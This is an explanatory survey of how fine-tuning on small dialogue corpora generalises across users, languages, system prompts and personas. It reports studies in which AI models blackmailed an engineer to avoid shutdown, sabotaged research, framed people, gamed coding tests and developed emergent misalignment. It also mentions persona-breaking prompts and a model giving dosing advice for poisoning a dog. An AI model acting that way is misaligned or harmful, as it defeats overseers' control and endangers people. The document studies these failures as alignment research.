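# Testing whether a dialogue-trained model generalises across users, languages and contexts

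## What does it mean for a dialogue-trained model to generalise?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. This first stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue almost any text in almost any manner. In the next stage, called fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller dataset to make it behave in a chosen way, such as answering politely or telling people with chest pain to see a doctor.

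A model fine-tuned on dialogue generalises to the extent that the behaviour it learned from its training conversations also appears in conversations they did not cover. The dataset may hold only a few hundred or a few thousand conversations, usually written by a handful of people in one language and with one kind of situation in mind. The model will talk to people of other ages and backgrounds, in other languages, about things the writers never thought of.

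### Training on examples and training on preferences

The simplest method trains the model on example replies. Each item pairs a prompt with the reply the developer wants, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that reply more probable. It minimises −log π(y|x) over the dataset, where x is the prompt, y the wanted reply and π(y|x) the probability the model gives to y after x. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method as the first step in building InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 13,000 prompts and a team of 40 contractors. The choice of examples matters a lot. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same small Llama model on two popular datasets and asked it about immigration throughout training. With WildChat, a collection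 of real conversations with OpenAI's models, the probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38, peaking within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the probability of a neutral stance barely changed, while that of a stance supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

Developers can also train a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank replies, trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model towards replies that the reward model scored highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the separate reward model. It gives each reply a score, r = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which measures how much more probable the reply has become than it is under a frozen reference copy of the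 model. Training minimises −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ turns any number into a probability and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. What the model learns from a pair therefore depends on how the two replies differ. If both replies tell the user to see a doctor but one is better written, the model mostly learns to write better. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference datasets hardly changed the stances a model had learned from example training, because both replies in a pair usually took similar stances.

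A curated corpus is a small training set that someone has written, selected or edited to show the target behaviour. The target behaviour is the conduct the developer wants, described precisely enough to score. One question in an early corpus is "Why does my boss yell?" The writer's outline was that people yell for many reasons and that the right response depends on the relationship. The finished answer gives anger, joy and loud rooms as reasons, advises against yelling back, and suggests asking for a private talk. Only the question and the answer went into training. Other corpora contain whole conversations, such as the dialogues from clinical experts used to fine-tune Therabot, a mental-health chatbot.

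### PALMS: eighty texts

The item about the boss comes from PALMS, the project that first made very small corpora look promising. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on 80 question-and-answer texts of 40 to 340 words each (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, 2021). The corpus was about 120 kilobytes, compared with 570 gigabytes for GPT-3's original training, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021).

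The work began with a customer's wish for respectful behaviour. Solaiman and Dennison grouped sensitive topics into eight categories (abuse, health, human characteristics, injustice, politics, relationships, sexual activity and terrorism) and wrote down a position on each, with reasons. On health, the model should not diagnose or prescribe, partly because the law restricts medical practice to licensed people. On beauty, it should treat attractiveness as subjective, because promoting one standard can reinforce unhealthy or imperialist ideals. The positions drew largely on US and international human rights law and on Western equality movements. But 70 of the 80 questions in the corpus covered broad subjects that had little to do with these positions, such as San Francisco's housing shortage. Only ten targeted categories where the model had done badly. One of the researchers wrote the first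 batch of answers herself. Both her answers and the model's output were substandard, so the pair hired a professional writer.

They used three measures:

- Human raters, who did not know which model had produced a reply, scored from 1 to 5 how well it matched the written position.
- Perspective API, an automatic service, estimated how likely a reader was to find the reply toxic. Solaiman and Dennison knew that such scores tend to flag African American English wrongly, and added the human ratings partly for that reason.
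- A word count looked at which descriptive word the model most often produced after openings such as "People would describe him as", varied by gender, religion and race.

They compared the tuned models with the originals and with control models fine-tuned on 100 well-written, neutral passages from books and Wikipedia. The control models were somewhat less toxic than the originals, but the models tuned on the 80 texts were even less toxic.

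This was real generalisation, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the corpus, but it was uneven. For the largest model, the average rating rose by 1.80 points on human characteristics (from 2.55 to 4.35) and by 0.21 on terrorism (from 3.26 to 3.47). The average gain over the eight categories was about one point, well below the first figure and well above the second. A reply with a decent rating could also contain a bad sentence. One test question was written in the voice of a child whose teacher was abusing them. The tuned model named the abuse and suggested telling the police, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice. Solaiman and Dennison called that sentence actively harmful. They had picked the reply because its rating was close to the category's average of 3.93 out of 5.

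Solaiman and Dennison described the positions in their corpus as the product of "one cultural lens", shaped by US law and industry, and did not present them as universally valid. They also warned that fixing positions for large groups of people can marginalise minority voices. They worked only in American English. Of their raters, 74% were white and none was over 54. The announcement left open who should be consulted about such a corpus, whether the method works in other languages, and how well it handles real users' prompts. Later experiments have tested how far the effects of small corpora generalise, but PALMS by itself shows a behaviour carrying over to new questions in the same format and language.

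### What changes between training and use

A difference between the conversations a model was trained on and those it has in use is called distribution shift. For a conversational model, it helps to separate changes in the user, the language and the setting. The user may, for example, be older, less educated, more anxious or from a different country than the users in the training data. The setting includes the topic, the length of the conversation, the tools the model can use, what is at stake, and the system prompt (instructions that the company running the model places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user).

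Researchers have studied some kinds of generalisation more than others. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, found that more than 30% of studies examined transfer between domains, while transfer between languages was among the least common subjects. The reviewers thought they might have missed some of the language work because it often goes by other names, but they also suspected that the field was centred on English.

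In practice, changes in user, language and context occur together. A retired farmer who writes in Spanish about her heart tablets differs in all three respects from the people who wrote an English office-assistant corpus. If the model does badly with her, the developer can't tell from that failure alone whether to recruit older writers, translate the corpus or add medical dialogues.

Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, ran into this problem with models that play a character in conversation. They fine-tuned eleven models on about 5,000 samples, roughly the size of a large curated corpus, and tested them with new users, new characters and rearranged dialogues. Changing the user carried the greatest risk. They attribute this to users choosing their own characters and topics. Someone who loves history, for example, will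 pick a historical figure and talk about history. They derive a mathematical limit on the loss of quality with separate terms for user, character and dialogue, and because users make these choices, a new kind of user can raise all three. User and language are hard to separate, though, and their own test changed both together. The new users had German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean linguistic and cultural backgrounds, so the result can't be attributed to either change alone.

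Differences between users, languages and contexts are also hard to separate in real traffic. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted WildChat prompts by time, place and type of user. They measured overlap with MAUVE, a score that is near 1 when two sets of text are alike. Random samples scored 0.96 against each other, groups of users who differed in when they started and how often they wrote scored 0.61, and different places scored only about 0.05. The study was restricted to English, yet its sample prompt from Paris is in French, so some of the difference between places may be due to language. The headline average "loss" of 73% is the share of comparisons, judged by GPT-4o, that a model lost to a rival trained on prompts from the target group, not a 73% fall in quality.

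To find the cause of a failure, a tester has to change one factor and keep the rest the same. In a paired test, for example, the tester can send the same request twice in the same language and change only the user's stated age. This isolates the effect of that one factor, but the tester also needs to test realistic conversations, where many factors vary at once.

### The same behaviour, in different words

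A test of generalisation has to specify what should stay the same across a model's replies. Suppose a child and a physician both ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The physician needs thresholds and treatment options. The child needs to be told, in short words, to put the bottle down and fetch an adult, and whom to call if they have already swallowed some. If the target behaviour is "give the information this person can safely act on, and get urgent cases to help", both replies show it, though they have hardly a sentence in common. A model that gave the child the physician's reply would not show the target behaviour, even though its replies would be consistent.

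Generalisation here means keeping the target behaviour across users, languages and settings, though the replies may differ. This makes testing harder, because somebody has to decide in advance which differences the user's situation justifies. A shorter explanation may be good judgement when the user is a child, but it is probably a fault when the user has a foreign name. A text-similarity score would treat the two cases alike.

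### Effect, gap and change in gap

Once each reply can be marked as a pass or a fail, we can compare results for different groups of users. For two groups, A and B, we can test both the starting model (the model before fine-tuning) and the tuned model on items not used in training.

| | Starting model | Tuned model | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 95% | +25 points |
| Group B | 65% | 80% | +15 points |
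| Gap (A − B) | 5 points | 15 points | +10 points |

The effect of fine-tuning is the change within one group. The gap is the difference between groups for one model. The change in the gap is the tuned model's gap minus the starting model's, and it always equals the difference between the two effects, here 25 − 15 = 10. It would be true to report either that training helped both groups or that it tripled the gap between them. The contrast is starker in failure rates, where group B began with slightly more failures than group A (35% against 30%) and ended with four times as many (20% against 5%).

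A tester needs all of these numbers. Without the starting model's results, a tester who finds a 15-point gap can't tell whether fine-tuning caused it or it was already there. And closing the gap isn't a success if it closed because results for group A got worse.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found this pattern in general-purpose chatbots, whose training sets were far larger than a curated corpus. They gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English and had the models guess the word. Before fine-tuning, the models did about equally badly with all three groups, at roughly 5% or 8% correct depending on the model. One round of training on examples then raised the accuracy of a model called Mistral by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian.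 Across the models tested, the disparity between groups grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Guessing a word is a skill, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a target behaviour such as referring people to a doctor, but there too every group can improve while the disparity grows.

The change in the gap can also depend on how the tester asks. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning reduced overall dialect bias when the model judged speakers one at a time. When it compared dialects directly, the bias shrank for some traits, such as rudeness, but grew for others, including intelligence and laziness.

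A single overall pass rate shows none of this. Suppose 5% of users belong to a group for which the model passes 60% of the time, and it passes 95% of the time for everyone else. If all users talk to it equally often, the overall rate is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 95% = 3% + 90.25% = 93.25%,

which looks fine. Yet the small group, with one conversation in twenty, suffers about 30% of all the failures. If the model failed that group every single time, the overall rate would still be 90.25%. And because the majority is nineteen times larger, a one-point improvement for the majority cancels a nineteen-point collapse for the minority, so a developer who tunes towards the overall rate can make that trade without noticing it.

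Reporting each group separately can reveal unexpected results. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to fine-tune models for the demographic groups they served worst. Before training, the five groups that the model Bielik served worst were all American. Afterwards, all five were elderly Chinese groups, and measured misalignment for one of them, men over 65, had risen by 251%. With another model, Qwen, training aimed at Chinese groups improved results for Americans but worsened them for the Chinese groups it didn't target.

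## How far does training on a small set of dialogues reach?

Fine-tuning on the 80 texts used in PALMS changed a model's answers to questions the texts didn't cover, and later work with small corpora has found similar generalisation. This happens because fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses in every conversation. A pre-trained model can already write in almost any manner, and a few hundred dialogues with a patient, careful speaker can make it more likely to write patiently and carefully, even on subjects the dialogues never mention.

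The same process does not determine what the model will learn. The replies in a small corpus may be careful, but they may also be long, formal, American and mostly about health. The data doesn't show which of these features the developer cared about.

### A thousand examples, then thirty dialogues

The best-known example of training on a small corpus is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a large Llama model on 1,000 prompts and replies. The researchers took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They varied the prompts as much as they could but kept the style of the replies uniform. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and tended to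 prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

In experiments with a smaller model, a sixteenfold increase in Stack Exchange examples did not improve the quality of replies. But training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than training on 2,000 well-written wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways too, so variety may not fully explain the result.

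Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a single exchange. When the researchers held ten live conversations with the model, it failed in 15 of 42 replies, and six of the conversations went wrong within three exchanges. They then added 30 multi-turn dialogues to the corpus, trained the model again and started ten conversations from the same prompts. The retrained model failed in 1 of 46 replies, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it probably learned this in pre-training and the dialogues made it use the ability. The effect was large, but the test covered only ten conversations per model, and the researchers scored the replies themselves.

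LIMA's ability to generalise across users is less clear. One group of the researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, drawing on their own interests and those of their friends. The researchers report significant contact between the two groups. Most of the test prompts were therefore new questions from people much like those in the first group.

The model handled harmful requests less consistently. The training corpus included 13 prompts with some malice or toxicity, answered with partial or full refusals, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse when the user only implied the harm. When one user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food that would "look natural", the model recommended a drug and gave dosing guidelines.

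### Does fine-tuning teach only style?

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Decent evidence supports part of this hypothesis. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews studies in which fine-tuning mainly changed the probabilities of stylistic words and left the model's representation of meaning largely intact.

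A small corpus also teaches style fastest, which can mislead a tester. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained models on increasing numbers of examples and classified the models' mistakes. About 100 examples fixed most formatting errors in mathematics, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

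One comparison used two copies of a Llama model, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the LIMA study's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. If polished writing can hide wrong arithmetic that well, it can presumably hide bad judgement too. A model trained on dialogues about medical caution might learn to sound cautious without getting better at recognising an emergency.

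Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "style". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity that can in principle be stated exactly:

C(T_δ | θ) = min{len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ}

C is the length of the shortest program P that reaches score δ on task T when it can use the trained model θ. That length includes any training data or extra weights the program carries. Nobody can compute this minimum, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. The tasks tested were maths, translation and following instructions. For some of them, a program of 151 kilobytes, close to the size of the PALMS corpus, was enough for strong performance.

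The amount of data needed depends on the target score and the starting model. Models that had only been pre-trained needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, while models that had already had fine-tuning and similar training needed far less. A small corpus should therefore work best when the starting model can nearly do the task already. None of the three tasks resembles deciding what to tell a frightened user, so the amount of data needed to teach that behaviour is unknown.

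### The same examples can teach different values

A small amount of data may be enough to change a model's behaviour without determining how it generalises. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wanted to teach a model to prefer affordable things, but they fine-tuned it only on chats expressing preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is American, or for no further reason.

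The researchers wrote two descriptions of how the model should think, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to American culture. They then generated documents discussing each description and trained one copy of a small Llama model on each set. This extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning is called midtraining. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

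The first copy came to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents and ordinary instruction data, but not on the cheese chats, showed these values less strongly. So the chats contributed, but their effect depended on what the model had learned before. Two developers who fine-tune different starting models on the same corpus may therefore get models that behave differently in situations it doesn't cover, and a test of cheese preferences alone would not reveal the difference.

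### Examples that give reasons

Putting reasons into the replies is one way to narrow down what a model learns from a corpus. The strongest evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its earlier research had placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where, for example, they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and some did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude 4's misconduct mostly to a gap in its training, because nearly all its training in good behaviour came from ordinary chats, whereas in these scenarios it was acting on its own with software tools.

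Before the training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three kinds of scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios (some 30 million tokens, which are words or parts of words), filtered so that the assistant never misbehaved. This lowered the rate only to 15%, a small drop for so many examples so close to the test.

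Next they generated replies with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, honesty and human oversight, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation every time, but now it tended to explain why. In one transcript it said that a proposed change to performance data would be falsification, that the measure behind it was unfair, and that it would object through proper channels. These explanations were in the replies users would see, because Claude's hidden "thinking" was switched off. With the best version of the instruction the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

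A dataset of three million tokens did as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test. It held conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier accident, and suggests quick automatic action only for measures that are easy to reverse. Three million tokens is probably a thousand to a few thousand conversations, about the size of a large curated corpus, though the model was a strong general-purpose chatbot.

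The conversations came from a pipeline with six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave, into sections.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem and a fair amount is at stake.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Generate a first reply, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
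6. Give Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the reply to fit that section as closely as possible.

Leaving out the fourth step raised misconduct to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the sixth raised it to 19%, almost the model's original rate. Without the rewrite, the first replies achieved surprisingly little, even though they were already written under an instruction to follow the constitution. This suggests that someone building a small corpus would gain more from revising replies against a written standard than from perfecting the prompts.

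Giving reasons in the training replies does seem to help a model generalise, but part of the gain may come from some other change in the text. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this on a small model with a trivial behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. Training on boxed maths answers made the model box 10% of its answers to other kinds of question. When each training reply also stated "I always put my final answer in" a box, the figure was 95%. But a sentence unrelated to boxes ("This is one question from a larger set of problems") also raised it, from 10% to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. In their other experiments, which are closer to real advice, replies that gave animal suffering as a reason produced more concern for animals on new prompts than replies that made the same recommendations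 on ordinary practical grounds.

### Training close to the test

Training on the near-test transcripts in the Anthropic experiments improved the score on the three scenarios but did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of behaviour and was not used in training. The model trained on advice did better in an older version of that audit.

Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

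The same thing can easily happen with a small corpus. Suppose a health assistant gives a child a bad answer about painkillers, and the developer adds twenty dialogues about children and painkillers. The model then passes the test, but the developer still doesn't know whether the model will recognise a child who asks about cleaning fluid, and the painkiller test can no longer help to show this. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as one particular trick for getting round a safeguard. If a failed test points to a wider fault, the developer needs other tests that nobody has used to write dialogues or choose between versions of the model.

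### An effect that faded and one that spread

Good behaviour does not always carry over so well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens. These were stories, news articles, textbook chapters and similar texts about AIs that choose the right action in a difficult situation. A second copy of the model was trained on documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third copy on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

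On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on textbook questions, which were a little less similar to the documents. In open chat, the copy trained on good examples of AI behaviour and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same on most tests. Both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. On tasks that involved using tools, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made questions of good conduct more salient to the model, however the stories ended, but has no firm explanation.

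A different OpenAI experiment from 2026 gave almost the opposite result. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of documents. For 5% of the training, they replaced the usual material with conversations about health and rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The other 95% was the same as for a comparison model.

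The model trained on health situations did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and 14 of those gains were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on one test. The average gain was 11 percentage points. One test used programming problems that a model could only "solve" by cheating. The health-trained model avoided cheating 40% of the time, versus 14% for the comparison model.

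Jagadeesh and colleagues ran further checks on a related model, trained on conversations from twelve fields. The reward mattered more than the subject matter. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten tests they checked improved significantly. The model also refused more often, with refusals in everyday chat rising from 1.5% to 2.7%. The refusals don't account for the gains, because the model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only cases where neither model refused. The gains were smaller with real users' messages, averaging 3.6 points on 16 tests built from actual traffic, against 9.1 over all 53 tests.

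### Why the results differ

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Kutasov and colleagues also trained on more than 300 million tokens of documents, about as much text as in OpenAI's trial, and this cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. But Anthropic's documents discussed the principles of one assistant, Claude, and the model then answered as Claude, whereas OpenAI's were mostly about what various fictional AIs did in particular situations. It seems plausible that a model connects documents like Anthropic's more readily with its own replies. When Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, misconduct rose considerably.

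The training that follows the documents probably matters too. Li and colleagues tested documents and example conversations, separately and together, on two Qwen models, using scenarios much like Anthropic's. The combination cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. OpenAI's trial had no conversations that taught the model to act on the documents, and it added a lot of unrelated training afterwards.

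Unrelated training can weaken a trained behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy took two finished models from the work of Li and colleagues and trained them further on harmless, general examples. At its worst point, the model trained only on example conversations had lost 88% of the improvement, while the one also trained on the documents had lost 39%. They ran this once for each model, so the exact figures may differ in another run. In the health experiment, the rewards for good conduct came during the general training, so that training had less opportunity to undo their effect.

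The training stage and the model also differ. OpenAI took its documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller models from scratch. Such documents made up about 1% of the training text, or some 5.5 billion tokens. The rate at which the models chose the wrong action fell from 45% to 9%. After fine-tuning it was still 9%, compared with 34% for a model trained without the documents, when both were instructed to be helpful and harmless. OpenAI used about a sixteenth as much text, added it later in training, and followed it with heavy training in reasoning. But Tice and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI also found an effect on those questions, though a smaller one. The main difference between the studies is that only OpenAI tested open conversation and tool use.

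It is also hard to judge how different two tests are. Health advice and computer code are very different subjects, but admitting that a medical study can't be verified and admitting that a program doesn't work both require honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that many of their tests may depend on a few shared tendencies of this kind. The training context also matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), new behaviour spread more widely when the model's manner under the training prompt was closer to its usual one.

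No experiment has varied all these factors one at a time, so these explanations are likely but not confirmed. A developer with a few thousand dialogues may find that a result from one model and training recipe does not hold for another.

### When harmful behaviour spreads

Bad behaviour can spread from narrow data in the same way. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In the original case, a model fine-tuned only on code with security holes endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny in unrelated conversations.

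In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising), trained models on harmful replies from one combination, and tested them on all twelve. Harm spread more readily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. A model that had learned to give bad financial advice was likely to give bad medical advice too, but less likely to write a harmful summary of a financial text. If good behaviour follows the same pattern, which they did not test directly, training on advice dialogues may have little effect on how the model tutors or summarises. Training the harmful models on good replies from almost any of the twelve combinations brought harmful replies close to zero.

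Well-meant data can also do some harm. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The most down-voted answers made the models worse across a broad range of questions, and the most up-voted answers did too, to a lesser degree. The harm varied across questions, so a handful of test questions could easily miss it. The researchers could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores from the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning.

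Reading the corpus, or the policy behind it, is a poor way to foresee such side effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained models on one value at a time, then measured how well each model followed the others. If a is the model's average score on some other value before training, and a′ its score afterwards, the spread is

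G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rose, and G = (a′ − a)/a if it fell.

A result of 0.5 means training closed half the remaining shortfall on the other value, and −1 means the model stopped following that value altogether. The similarity of two values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured spread between them. The similarity of the model's internal activity when it applied the two values had a higher correlation, 0.45, but still left much of the spread unexplained. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer who wants a warmer assistant should therefore test its accuracy too.

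None of these studies varied the users' demographics and compared the results. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained and tested the trait of applying fair standards to everyone, but they report it as a single score. In the advice conversations, Claude wrote the users' messages, and Kutasov and colleagues had to tell it that these messages were too long and tidy to sound like real people. The experiments give good evidence that training on health conversations can change how a model writes code, but no evidence that the behaviour also extends to conversations with, for example, a seventy-year-old who describes her symptoms in short, misspelt messages.

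## Does the trained behaviour hold when the conversation changes?

A woman asks a health assistant, in English, about her heart tablets. She may reach it through a pharmacy's app that adds its own system prompt. She may mention chest pain in her fortieth message instead of her first, or use a version that can book appointments. The user and the language stay the same, so if the model sends her to a doctor in one case but not another, the setting is probably the cause.

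### Training under one system prompt and testing under others

Developers often put the same system prompt in front of every training example. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* measures how much the trained behaviour depends on that prompt. In one real case, OpenAI rewarded a model for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona, and its chatbot began mentioning goblins in conversations where they were irrelevant.

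The researchers taught two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly in maths, confirming a user's wrong answer, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Some of the training data looked harmless. To teach the models to confirm wrong answers, the researchers used 1,000 exchanges in which the user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model praised them. The user gave wrong answers only in the test.

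They chose 15 system prompts, ranging from "You are a helpful assistant" to one that cast the model as a homunculus born of alchemy. They trained a separate copy for each combination of model, behaviour and prompt, which made 2 × 4 × 15 = 120 copies. Then they tested each copy on new questions, under its own training prompt and under others. This gives a grid for each behaviour, with a row for each training prompt and a column for each test prompt. Each row gets a narrowness score:

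narrowness = rate under the training prompt − mean rate under the other prompts

The mean leaves out any prompt that explicitly asks for the behaviour. Here are three invented models:

| | Training prompt | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D | Mean of B, C and D | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Model 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% | 60% | 30 points |
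| Model 3 | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 4 points |

Model 3 has hardly learned the behaviour, yet it has the lowest score, which would normally mean that the behaviour generalises well. Models 1 and 2 have the same score, although Model 2 never shows the behaviour under prompt D. A tester should therefore publish the whole row, with the starting model's rates beside it.

How well the trained behaviour carried over to other prompts varied widely. After goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. The coding trick carried over completely, at 69.0% under the training prompt and 69.5% under others. But in an experiment that averaged results over three training prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of replies under the training prompt and only 0.4% under others.

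To explain the variation, the researchers propose that a model's default persona, the one it adopts without special instructions, influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona should therefore affect the model's behaviour under every other prompt too. They tested this by running 10,000 web texts through each untrained model under each system prompt and averaging its internal activity at the end of the input. The further a prompt's average was from the default prompt's average, the less widely behaviour trained under that prompt tended to generalise. Averaged over the four behaviours, the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

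These correlations leave roughly half the variation unexplained for Qwen and two thirds for Llama. They also don't establish that distance causes narrowness, since an odd prompt differs from a plain one in many ways. A second experiment makes a causal link more plausible. Before teaching a behaviour, the researchers trained the model to respond under a particular prompt as it would by default. Narrowness then fell in all nine combinations they tried, in one case from 34.6 points to 2.0. They still recommend using distance only to rank training prompts, not to predict how far a behaviour will spread. None of the four behaviours is much like deciding whether a frightened user needs an ambulance, and the researchers tested only system prompts, not settings that build up over several messages.

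A developer who wants a behaviour to appear everywhere should probably train with a plain system prompt or none, rather than one that sets up an elaborate character. The behaviour may then be hard to switch off with a later system prompt. Researchers trained Qwen to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt. When they added a prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, whereas the original model accepted none.

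### A character that survives attempts to break it

Users can also try to talk a model out of its trained behaviour. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, in three stages. First, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each persona, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". Next, a larger model answered prompts while following the constitution, the small model answered without it, and preference training taught the small model to favour the larger model's answers. Finally, the small model generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on those.

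To test whether the trained personas held, they took 500 prompts and added one of eight instructions to drop the persona, for example to "ignore any notions of role-play" and respond naturally. They trained a separate classifier to recognise which of the 11 personas had produced a reply. A persona counted as having held if the classifier still identified it correctly.

Maiya and colleagues found that fine-tuning was more robust on average than two methods that don't change the model's weights. Personas that came only from a system prompt often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes, held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and it tended to produce exaggerated or incoherent text.

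In a further test, the original model wrote the first reply and the fine-tuned model responded to "Tell me more". Models with only the first round of training sometimes reverted to the style of the first reply. The classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. Adding the self-generated data raised the scores to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

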